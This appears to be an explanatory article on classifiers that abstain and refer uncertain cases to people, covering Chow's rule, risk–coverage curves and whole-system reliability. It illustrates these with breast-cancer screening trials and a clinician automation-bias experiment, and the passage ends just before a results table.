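# When an automated system cannot classify a case: referral to people and the reliability of the whole

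## What it means for a machine to pass a case to a person

Automated classifiers sort cases into categories. For example, they may label a scan as showing a tumour or not, or a radar track as an airliner or a missile. Most such systems return an answer for every input, even when that answer is little better than a guess. Engineers can instead allow the system to return no answer for some inputs and have a person decide those cases. Researchers in pattern recognition have studied this arrangement since the 1950s, mostly under the names "reject option" and "selective classification".

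Referral is meant to let the machine handle the easy cases, which make up most of the work, and give people more time for the rest. Whether this makes the whole system more reliable depends on how well people decide the cases that reach them, which are not a random sample of all cases.

An automated system abstains when it returns no verdict on a case, and it refers a case when it passes it to a person to decide. The cases it decides without a person are the kept cases, and their share of all cases is the coverage, c. The human fallback is the people, time, tools and procedures that handle referred cases. Its accuracy, h, is the share of referred cases that people decide correctly under their actual working conditions. System reliability, R, is the share of all cases, kept and referred, that end in a correct decision.

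### Why a system cannot classify a case

A program that labels photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant may be unable to classify a photograph for different reasons. Sometimes the evidence is ambiguous because the lesion has features that occur in both groups, and no analysis of the photograph alone would settle which label is right. Sometimes the input is unusable because the photograph is blurred, dark or mostly covered by a thumb. Occasionally a photograph shows a disease that never appeared in the training pictures, so neither label fits.

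The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides refusals into two kinds, ambiguity and novelty, and lists broken sensors among the sources of novelty. In practice, unusable input should be a separate kind because its remedy is different. When a photograph is blurred, taking another may fix the problem, but a dermatologist can do little more with the blurred one than the program could. Hendrickx and colleagues also point out that more training data does not resolve ambiguity if the input lacks the information needed to decide the case.

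Classifiers usually decide when to abstain by using a confidence score, which detects ambiguity much better than novelty. A two-class neural network produces one number for each class, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the gap g between them into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−g)). A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. The two class probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "neither". An ambiguous lesion has features of both classes, so the gap is small and the low score reflects the ambiguity. For an input that belongs to neither class, the gap can be any size, so the confidence can be high.

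*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier can label it with high confidence, because training gave the network no reason to learn what distinguishes animals from aircraft. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a further, geometric reason for overconfidence in ReLU networks, a common type. These networks compute functions made of linear pieces, so once an input is far enough from the training data, moving it further in almost any direction widens the gap between the class scores and pushes the confidence towards 1.

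In practice, confidence scores often fail to flag images from unfamiliar classes. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers on pictures from classes outside their training set, with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of ordinary images. On average, the confidence-based methods also accepted more than 60 percent of the foreign images. The opposite mistake also occurred. Ordinary photographs that contain several objects, and so have several defensible labels, got low confidence scores that were hard to distinguish from those of foreign images. Given one of each, the method correctly picked the foreign image about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

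Other detectors use the features the network has learned to measure how far an input lies from the training examples, so they share part of the same problem. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the network represented the dogs much like cats, and a distance-based detector did hardly better than chance. Larger models and more data helped slowly. Adding an "anything else" class helped when its examples resembled the novel cases that turned up later, which designers can seldom arrange. All of this concerns classifiers with a fixed list of classes. A system with much broader training would recognise the airplane, but its experience would still have limits.

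Conformal prediction is one technique whose output separates the reasons a case could not be classified. The program tries each possible label on the new case and checks how strange the case would look under that label, compared with the examples it already has. It keeps the labels under which the case is not too strange. For two classes, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, interpret one remaining label as a verdict, two as ambiguity and none as novelty. A person who receives the case could use that distinction. But the method's error guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and if the measure of strangeness comes from the classifier itself, the method may still accept the airplane as a normal cat.

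*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) recommends ignoring the score for inputs in regions with few or no training examples. Distance from the boundary between classes means little there, so a person should always examine cases with a rare combination of features.

### Abstaining, referring and the default action

A machine can abstain from deciding a case without referring it to a person, though much of the technical literature conflates the two. A referral requires somebody with the authority and the means to decide. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), which deals with systems that rank options, abstaining often means falling back on a standard ranking or withholding an automated intervention, neither of which has to involve a person.

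A referral also takes time, and until someone decides, the system must take a default action, such as stopping, carrying on or treating the case as negative. If a screening programme files unanswered referrals as healthy, each sick patient among them becomes a false negative, even though no one judged the case. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that human intervention suits applications with long enough time scales. When a system has milliseconds to act, only a mechanism that halts operations in a reasonable way, like the dead man's switch on a train, will work. In such settings the default action is effectively the decision, and the person who gets the referral deals with its consequences.

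### Chow's rule

When should a machine refer? C. K. Chow gave the classic answer in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Let a wrong verdict cost 1, a right one nothing, and a referral d. If the most probable class for a case has probability p, the machine's best verdict is wrong with probability 1 − p, so keeping the case costs 1 − p on average. Referring it costs d. The machine should therefore refer when 1 − p is greater than d, which is to say when

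p < 1 − d.

The confidence threshold is 1 − d, so it is 0.8 when d = 0.2. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes what happens with two classes. The machine answers "positive" if the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and refers everything in between. If d is 0.5 or more, a two-class machine never needs to refer a case, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

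Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the referral rates. A case exactly on the threshold has an error probability of d, so one can add up the expected errors by moving the threshold step by step and counting the cases that cross it, without knowing the correct answers. This method requires true probabilities, which the machine does not have for novel inputs.

Designers have to choose a value for the cost d. *Learning with Rejection* suggests using the price of additional medical tests, or of routing a caller to a customer representative, but it is often hard to put that on the same scale as a missed cancer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that designers can do without d if they either fix the error rate they will tolerate on kept cases and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise the error rate. Either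 way, the best policy has the same form as Chow's. It ranks the cases by expected error and refers those above a threshold, with at most a random draw among cases exactly on it. A clinic that can read 200 referrals a day can use that number to set its coverage.

The rule does not account for the person who receives the case. Its referral cost is the same for every case, whoever receives it and however many others are waiting. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) made this assumption explicit. It proved that the standard way of training a classifier to reject is a special case of a broader problem. In that special case, the person's expected loss is the same on every example, as it would be with an oracle who never errs.

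The threshold for referral should depend on how often the doctor is right. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 whoever makes it, the doctor's time counts as a loss of t per case, and the doctor is right on a share h of referred cases. The expected loss from a referral is then t + (1 − h). A designer who assumes the doctor is always right and sets t at 0.05 will choose a threshold of 0.95. If the doctor is in fact right on 80 percent of these cases, the expected loss is 0.25 and the threshold should be 0.75. With the threshold at 0.95, the machine will refer some cases that it would have classified correctly 90 percent of the time, even though the doctor is right on only 80 percent.

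The value of h also varies from case to case. Madras and colleagues imagine a melanoma detector that is poor at recognising unpigmented melanomas and passes them to a doctor who is even worse at it. It would be better for the machine to answer in these cases, despite its low confidence. Methods for "learning to defer" take this variation into account. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) states the ideal rule, which refers a case when the person is more likely than the machine to be right about it.

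### The risk–coverage curve

Each threshold gives a coverage and an error rate on the kept cases, called the selective risk. The risk–coverage curve plots these pairs for all thresholds. One can draw it by sorting the test cases from most to least confident, then measuring the error rate among the top 10 percent, the top 20 percent, and so on up to all of them. The curve starts low and climbs towards the machine's ordinary error rate if the confidence score is useful, but is flat if the score is worthless, because the machine then keeps a random sample.

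The machine's overall accuracy limits how good the curve can be. If a machine is right on 90 percent of all cases and its score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, it can keep up to 90 percent of the cases without an error. At 95 percent coverage it would have to accept some wrong answers, and its accuracy would be 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this perfect ordering as its benchmark. Real curves fall short of it, partly because some cases are inherently unpredictable and partly because the score puts cases in the wrong order.

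When a machine refers a fixed share of cases to people, the ones it refers depend on how its confidence scores rank them. Engineers often "calibrate" these scores so that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80 percent of the time. Calibration usually stretches or compresses the scale but leaves the ranking nearly unchanged, so the machine refers almost exactly the same cases. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) reports this result for a model that traces blood vessels in retinal images pixel by pixel. Rescaling the scores did not improve referral, but the choice of uncertainty measure and referral rule had a large effect. The best pairing cut the error rate on kept pixels by about 80 percent while referring a quarter of all pixels, and a poor pairing achieved less than a third of that reduction with the same model and images.

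A curve is evidence only about the kinds of cases in its test data. If the data contain no blurred photographs or unfamiliar diseases, a good curve doesn't show how the system would handle either. The curve also covers only the cases that the system keeps. Maganti's 80 percent is a reduction in errors among the pixels that the model kept, and how well a reviewer would classify the other quarter has to be measured separately.

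### From kept cases to the whole

Write a for the machine's accuracy on the kept cases. The reliability of the whole is then

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *READY or Not* to judge whether a company can deploy an AI agent under human review. In that setting, h can also cap the reliability that can be reached, however much review is done. They caution that h may change with the threshold, because the cases it selects may be harder than average.

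To find out whether the machine improves matters, one has to compare R with what people would achieve if they decided everything. Call that accuracy H. It is an average too. If people working unaided are right on a share u_k of the cases the machine would keep, and on a share u_r of those it would refer, then H = c·u_k + (1 − c)·u_r. Subtracting gives

R − H = c(a − u_k) + (1 − c)(h − u_r).

The term multiplied by c compares the machine with people on the cases the machine keeps. The term multiplied by (1 − c) compares how people do on the referred cases with and without the referral arrangement.

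Suppose a machine keeps 80 percent of cases and is right on 98 percent of those, while people deciding every case are right on 95 percent. If people were as accurate on referred cases as they are on average, R would be 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.974, compared with 0.95 for people alone.

Now suppose the referred cases are harder and people get 80 percent of them right, with or without the machine, so that h = u_r = 0.80. Then R = 0.784 + 0.160 = 0.944, which is below the 0.95 that people reach alone. The machine makes the whole slightly less reliable, even though it gets 98 percent of the cases it keeps right, because people do better on those same cases. If people average 0.95 overall and only 0.80 on the hard fifth, they must get u_k = 0.79/0.80 = 98.75 percent of the easy cases right.

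The same thing in whole cases, for every thousand:

| | Errors on the 800 kept cases | Errors on the 200 referred cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Machine keeps 800, h = 0.80 | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| Machine keeps 800, h = 0.83 | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Machine keeps 800, h = 0.95 | 16 | 10 | 26 |

For the combined system to match people working alone, h must reach (0.95 − 0.784)/0.20 = 0.83. People must therefore be three percentage points more accurate on the hard cases than they would have been without the machine. At this coverage, each one-point drop in a, the machine's accuracy on the cases it keeps, raises the required h by four points, so a machine that was right on 97 percent of them would need h to be 0.87. An organisation might still accept the 56 errors to reduce costs, since people now read 200 cases instead of 1,000, but it should not present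 this as a gain in accuracy. The count also treats all errors alike, although a missed tumour and a needless biopsy clearly differ.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports results that bear on how realistic the pessimistic assumption is, although its fallback was a second language model, Gemma 4 31B-it, instead of a person. On 1,218 test prompts, the first model alone was right on 92.7 percent and Gemma alone on 87.5 percent. Sending Gemma the 10 percent of prompts on which the first model was least confident raised the combined accuracy to 93.4 percent, but sending the least confident half lowered the accuracy to 87.7 percent. If the first model's confidence ranking was at all informative, it did at least as well on the half it kept as it did overall. The identity then implies that Gemma was right on at most 83 percent of the half it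 received, compared with 87.5 percent of all prompts, so the prompts that were harder for the first model were also harder for Gemma.

People may differ more from the machine than one language model does from another. Nalisnick and colleagues stress that a doctor who has treated a patient for years has information that no model received, which is how a person can outperform even a statistically perfect classifier. A person's performance also depends on why the case was referred. Anyone can recognize an airplane in a set of cat and dog photographs, but nobody can classify a blurred photograph, and an ambiguous lesion is likely to be hard for the dermatologist as well. So u_r depends on the mix of reasons for referral, and a designer who has not examined that mix does not know u_r.

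That leaves h − u_r, the gap between how people handle these cases as referrals and how they would have handled them in the ordinary run of work. This gap does not depend on the classifier's own accuracy. The message that arrives with the case can affect it. If the message shows the machine's tentative answer, it can cause automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Workload also affects the gap, but the mathematical models mostly leave it out. According to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), all existing methods for learning to defer treat human performance as constant over time, with neither fatigue nor learning. People's attention may lapse when they have watched a machine for hours before a case arrives, and their skills may fade when they no longer get the ordinary cases that kept them in practice. The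 gap can also be positive. With the same staff, a department that used to read 1,000 cases and now reads 200 could spend five times as long on each.

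## Breast screening in Europe: radiologists read what the software leaves unclassified

European breast screening programmes have tried referral from software to radiologists on hundreds of thousands of women, and they record which of those women turned out to have cancer. Their results give values for several of the quantities that determine whether referral makes the whole process more reliable.

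### Double reading

In the German screening programme, women aged 50 to 69 have two mammograms (X-ray images) taken of each breast, and two radiologists examine the set independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion persists, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women who went through this process. Out of every 1,000 women, about 118 had their case discussed in a conference and 42 were recalled, of whom 10 had a biopsy and 6 had breast cancer.

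Programmes pay for a second radiologist because one radiologist alone misses many cancers. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 examinations, the first reader's recalls led to 6.2 cancer diagnoses per 1,000 women, and the second reader's recalls raised this to 7.0. False alarms also rose, from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000. Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022) report in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* that 23 percent of the cancers found by screening in Norway had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists.

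System reliability R is a poor measure on its own because only about 6 in 1,000 screened women have cancer. A program that called every mammogram normal would be right 99.4 percent of the time. Researchers therefore report sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the screening flags, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it does not flag. The formula for R still works when applied to each group separately, with that group's own coverage and accuracies.

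Sensitivity also takes a long time to measure. A cancer that screening misses may be diagnosed only later, before the woman's next screening appointment, as an interval cancer. Researchers do not know how many false negatives there were until they have waited for these diagnoses.

### Two thresholds and a safety net

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed an arrangement they call decision referral. A neural network gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and two thresholds divide the scores into three ranges:

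- Below the lower threshold, the software tags the examination "normal" and prepares a normal report.
- Between the thresholds, it abstains. A radiologist reads the examination with no hint from the software.
- Above the upper threshold, a "safety net" is ready. The radiologist still reads the examination unaided first. Only if they judge it normal does an alert appear, marking the suspicious area and asking them to reconsider.

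The safety net alerts radiologists only after they have formed an opinion, which is meant to limit automation bias.

Leibig and colleagues set the two thresholds separately, using data reserved for this purpose, whereas Chow's rule derives both from a single referral cost. In their main configuration, 97 percent of the cancers scored above the lower threshold and 98 percent of the healthy examinations scored below the upper one. They then simulated the arrangement on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites whose images were not used in training. They weighted the cases to match a real screening population.

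| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of examinations correctly tagged normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Referral, thresholds at 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, thresholds at 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, thresholds at 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The software alone had lower sensitivity and specificity than a radiologist. In the main configuration, the software and radiologist together did better than the radiologist alone, by 2.6 percentage points of sensitivity and 1.0 of specificity. This is possible because the software was very good on the cases where its score was extreme. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy examination, was 0.982 on those cases and 0.951 over all cases. The other two configurations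 trade missed cancers against needless recalls, and the choice between them depends on how many needless recalls a programme will accept to find one more cancer.

For the referred examinations, Leibig and colleagues' simulation used the verdicts that radiologists had recorded years earlier in ordinary practice, without any AI. They thus assumed that radiologists decide a case equally well when it arrives as a referral (h = u_r), so the whole simulated gain comes from the cases the software classified itself. They also assumed that nobody would overrule the software on those cases.

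The comparison is also with one radiologist, whereas two is usual. The test data contained only cancers that double reading had found, so the 87.2 percent is the share of those that a single reader caught. The 2.6-point gain consists of cancers that one reader had missed but a colleague had already flagged. Vara, the Berlin company that develops the software, funded the study, took part in the analysis and employed several of the authors.

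### What radiologists did with the tags

Eisemann and colleagues' study, PRAIM, followed women screened at 12 German sites that used Vara's product between July 2021 and February 2023. Unlike in the simulation, radiologists still opened every examination, including those the software tagged as normal, so strictly speaking the software handled no cases alone. It tagged 56.7 percent of examinations as normal and turned on the safety net for 1.5 percent, which left about 42 percent unclassified.

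Each of the 119 radiologists chose, examination by examination, whether to use Vara's viewer or their ordinary software, so women were not assigned to the two groups at random. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers had used the viewer. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags in the work list before choosing. Some read the normal examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to the other software for the rest, partly because consensus conferences run more smoothly when everybody has used the same program. As a result, the AI group had a larger share of easy cases, with a normal tag on 59.4 percent of its examinations, compared with 53.3 percent in the control group.

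Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the examinations according to which radiologists had read them and whether the software had tagged them normal. After weighting, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The unweighted figures were 6.4 and 6.0.

The weighting matters even more for recalls. Before weighting, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group. After weighting, the rates were 37.4 and 38.3. So the finding that the AI group had more cancers detected without more recalls depends on the correction being right. In one of several checks on the correction, Eisemann and colleagues substituted a placebo for the AI in the analysis, and the difference in detection shrank to 0.8 percent, as it should. But the confidence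 interval ran from −9.9 to +11.6 percent, so a moderate bias is still possible. The dataset is public, so others can try different corrections.

Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Its detection rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Finding disease that would never have harmed the woman is of doubtful benefit, and it takes years of follow-up to know whether the extra diagnoses include such cases.

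For 3,959 examinations in the AI group, the safety net was set to alert any radiologist who judged the images normal. It did so in 2,233 of them, and in 1,077 the radiologist changed the verdict. The programme recalled 541 of those women and diagnosed cancer in 204, about an eighth of all the cancers in the AI group. That is 38 cancers per 100 recalls, compared with 14.5 in the group as a whole. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, although in double reading the other radiologist might have flagged some of them. Radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the alerts, and when the study appeared it was still unknown whether they were right to do so.

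Radiologists seldom disagreed with the "normal" tag, and they found few cancers when they did. They sent 8,032 of the 154,891 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 women. Twenty had cancer, or one for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every six recalls among the remaining examinations. The 20 do not include any cancers that both the software and the readers missed, which would appear later as interval cancers or at the next screening.

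The radiologists' median reading time was 16 seconds for an examination tagged normal, 30 seconds for an unclassified one and 99 seconds for one with the safety net. This fits the idea that referral lets people spend their effort on the hard cases. But Eisemann and colleagues could measure times only in Vara's viewer, so the data cannot show whether radiologists gave unclassified examinations more time than they would have without the software. Those examinations may take longer to read either way.

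People read all the examinations described so far, but Eisemann and colleagues also modelled a scenario in which nobody reads the normal-tagged ones. In the recorded results, they changed the final verdict on every normal-tagged examination in the AI group to "normal", which cancelled the recalls and the 20 diagnoses. Detection was still 16.7 percent higher than in the control group, recalls were 15.0 percent lower, and radiologists had 56.7 percent fewer examinations to read. They left the radiologists' verdicts on the other examinations unchanged, thereby assuming, as in the 2022 simulation, that people would read those examinations no differently if they saw no others.

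Vara was also involved in this study. It monitored the software's predictions while the study ran, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper with researchers from the University of Lübeck and radiologists from the screening sites.

### A randomised trial in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Sweden avoided the problem of radiologists choosing their own cases by randomly assigning 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a radiologist still read every examination. The software sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and it marked suspicious areas in the images.

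*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives the trial's detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and reports that AI reduced reading by 44.2 percent. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). These results are good evidence against a substantial rise in missed cancers, but they do not establish a fall.

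Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. The sensitivity figures follow from the rates; for example, 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) is about 80.5 percent. Most of the improvement comes from the 1.4 additional cancers per 1,000 that screening found, and only a little from the 0.2 fewer that appeared afterwards. If some of the additional cancers would never have caused symptoms, the rise in sensitivity overstates the benefit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the additional cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests many were worth finding early. It also reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce the method.

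MASAI is the best evidence here that sorting examinations by software can reduce radiologists' work without worsening results. Since the software also marked the images, the trial does not show how much of the effect came from the sorting and how much from the marks. It also does not show what would happen if no radiologist read the low-risk examinations.

### Do people and software find the same examinations hard?

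Referral would clearly help if the software and the radiologists struggled with different images, because the software would then refer only the cases that people find easy. Data from a team led by Sarah Verboom at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands bear on this. The team applied a model to 41,469 examinations from Utrecht, made between 2003 and 2018. For each examination, the model produced a probability of cancer and a measure of how uncertain that probability was. The measure that worked best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. Entropy is highest when cancer and no cancer are equally likely and falls to zero as either becomes certain.

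In the simulation, two radiologists read every examination on which the model was uncertain. The model alone decided the rest, including whether to recall the woman. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, whose journal published the study, reports that 61.9 percent of examinations still went to radiologists. The arrangement would have detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for double reading, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9. The model's AUC was 0.96 on the examinations it was certain about and 0.87 on the uncertain ones, so it did perform worse on the cases it referred to radiologists.

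Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was less certain about. Verboom gave no figure, but this supports the pessimistic assumption that people are less accurate on the referred cases, even though the fallback here is specialists instead of a language model. The uncertain examinations came more often from younger women with dense breasts, whose tissue can hide a tumour from any reader.

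Even a confident mistake by the model showed some of this overlap. Among the cancers that double reading had found, the simulated arrangement missed only one by confidently classifying the mammogram as normal. The woman was 52, and her mammogram had also divided the radiologists. The first saw nothing, the second was suspicious, and she was recalled only after arbitration.

However, the overlap is only partial. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers that radiologists had not flagged at screening. (Tomosynthesis is a form of mammography that images the breast in thin layers.) When radiologists reviewed the images knowing the diagnosis, they still saw no sign of cancer in 19 of them. AI software gave a raised risk score and marked the right place in 16 of the 46, and in another 11 it marked the wrong place. Referral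 cannot help when a cancer leaves no sign in the image, but software can detect some cancers that a person has missed, and Vara's safety net is designed to catch cases of this kind.

### When nobody reads the easy examinations

Taking the easy negatives away changes the pile that people work through. Suppose a share π of all examinations show cancer, the software removes a share c of the examinations as normal, and a share m of the cancers goes with them. The share of cancers in what remains is

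π(1 − m)/(1 − c).

If m is close to zero, removing half of the examinations nearly doubles the proportion of cancers among those that remain. Larsen and colleagues simulated this on 122,969 Norwegian examinations, in which double reading had found 752 cancers. The software, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the examinations at each score. The last column is calculated from their counts.

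| Scores left unread | Share of examinations still read | Cancers kept, of 752 | Cancers per 1,000 examinations read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 752 | 6 |
| 1 to 5 | 50% | 735 | 12 |
| 1 to 7 | 30% | 719 | 19 |
| 1 to 9 | 10% | 653 | 53 |

Leaving the lower half unread would miss 17 cancers, and to make up for that, the radiologists would have to find 17 more in the upper half than they did in practice. There was some room for this, because 45 examinations in that half had gone to a consensus conference without leading to a diagnosis, and the women later developed interval cancers. The question is whether radiologists would catch more of those 45 if they had half as many images to read and twice the concentration of cancers among them.

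Referral does not always raise the concentration of cancer among the examinations left to radiologists. When the software also decides the most suspicious cases, it removes cancers as well as healthy examinations from the radiologists' pile. In Verboom's data, cancer was about as common among the uncertain examinations (8.6 per 1,000) as among the certain ones (9.8), and Leibig and colleagues expected the same of their referred cases. In PRAIM, by contrast, the most suspicious examinations still went to radiologists. Calculated from Eisemann and colleagues' counts, the cancer rate in the AI group was 15.7 per 1,000 among examinations without a normal tag, compared with 6.4 in the whole group.

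A higher proportion of cancers among the cases can change how people judge them. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three breast radiologists read 758 old screening examinations from a Stockholm hospital, half of them from women who had received a cancer diagnosis within two years. The radiologists followed the usual routine of double reading and consensus, and did not know the proportion of cancers. Their sensitivity was 81 percent, compared with 61 percent when other radiologists had read the same images in ordinary screening, but their specificity was 67 percent, compared with 98. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and unintentionally began to flag weaker signs.

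Some of the difference may have other causes. The radiologists were not the ones who did the original screening, they had no earlier images for comparison, and their readings did not decide whether any woman was recalled. Half of the examinations showed cancer, about ten times the highest proportion in any row of the Norwegian table. The study is therefore good evidence that a shift can happen, but a poor guide to its size in a working programme. The direction of the shift still matters, because a programme with a specificity of 67 percent would recall a third of the healthy women it screened.

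Whether radiologists are mistaken to lower their standard in this way depends on whether the software adds to what they can see themselves. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an examination shows cancer are the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the image. If the software's failure to clear an examination reflects something the radiologist has not noticed, it is additional evidence and justifies some extra suspicion. If the radiologist has already seen everything the software used, the image indicates the same chance of cancer however many other examinations there are to read, and the standard should not change. Radiologists cannot easily tell which situation they are in, but a programme can at least monitor its recall and detection rates together after the software is introduced, as Al-Bazzaz and colleagues recommend.

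After six weeks, the same readers reread the images with the scores and marks of an AI system whose threshold matched ordinary screening. Specificity recovered to 86 percent, and sensitivity fell to 75 percent. The readers found 16 cancers they had missed the first time, but missed 39 they had found then. They had shifted towards the software's stricter threshold for flagging a case, and were most easily swayed when the signs in the image were faint. When they dropped a suspicion based on faint signs, though, they were more often right than wrong.

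A prospective Spanish trial tested a strategy in which Transpara classified each examination, those at low risk counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the others. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Córdoba published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, and Allegretto reports on it in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. It included 31,301 women, screened between 2022 and 2024. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, adds that every examination also went through standard double reading, so the trial compared both strategies on the same women.

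The number of readings fell by 63.6 percent. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8 to 5.5 percent, both increases of about 15 percent. For every 1,000 women, screening found one more cancer and recalled about six more healthy women. The proportion of recalled women who had cancer stayed at about 13 percent.

Detection and recalls would both be expected to rise if the radiologists had begun to flag weaker signs because a larger share of the examinations they read contained cancer. The results by technique count against this as the whole explanation. With ordinary mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, both stayed about the same, although the software had removed slightly more of the workload (65.5 percent, against 62.1). If the higher concentration of cancers alone had changed the radiologists'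 judgement, it should have changed it with both techniques. The AI support that radiologists had in this strategy may have mattered more for ordinary mammograms, but the trial did not test its effect separately from that of the higher concentration of cancers.

Reducing readings by 63.6 percent frees a smaller share of a radiologist's time. The median of 16 seconds in PRAIM suggests that the examinations removed are the quick ones, and each additional recall brings further tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* also found that Norwegian breast radiologists spent only about 9 percent of their working days on screening images in 2024. Even if every reading took equally long, removing 63.6 percent of them would free about 6 percent of those radiologists' time.

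## Clinicians who are told that the model has abstained

The breast screening simulations assumed that people decide a referred case as they would any other. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Selective prediction means showing people some of a model's predictions and withholding those that are probably wrong. When the system withheld its wrong predictions, the clinicians gave fewer needless treatments than when it showed those predictions, but they failed to give needed treatments about as often.

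### The experiment

The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which makes people severely short of breath. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Some patients have two or all three, and others have none. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD, so each patient requires three separate decisions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record, and the average of their ratings served as the correct answer.

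Most participants were hospital physicians, and about a quarter were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each worked through nine written cases that included the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They rated the likelihood of each possible cause from 0 to 100, then selected the treatments they would give.

Clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI to provide a baseline. For the other six, a model scored each possible cause from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more meant that the cause was likely. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see either all of these scores (125 clinicians) or the scores with some withheld (134 clinicians). In place of a withheld score, the screen showed the message "the model defers to you". The scores for the patient's other possible causes stayed visible.

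After the three cases without AI, clinicians in the second group took a comprehension check on what this message meant. They could answer that the tool did not believe the patient had the condition, that it did, or that it "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and they should make their own assessment. They could continue the survey only after choosing the third answer.

Jabbour and colleagues chose which predictions to withhold by comparing them with the known diagnoses. Of the 135 predictions (three for each patient), they chose 28 on which the model did very badly. About 11 percent of the 28 were correct, because real selection methods sometimes withhold correct predictions. Both groups saw the other 107 predictions, of which 91 percent were correct. Three of each clinician's six AI cases included at least one of the 28.

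### Fewer needless treatments, but as many missed ones

The table covers only decisions on the 28 selected predictions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the baseline.

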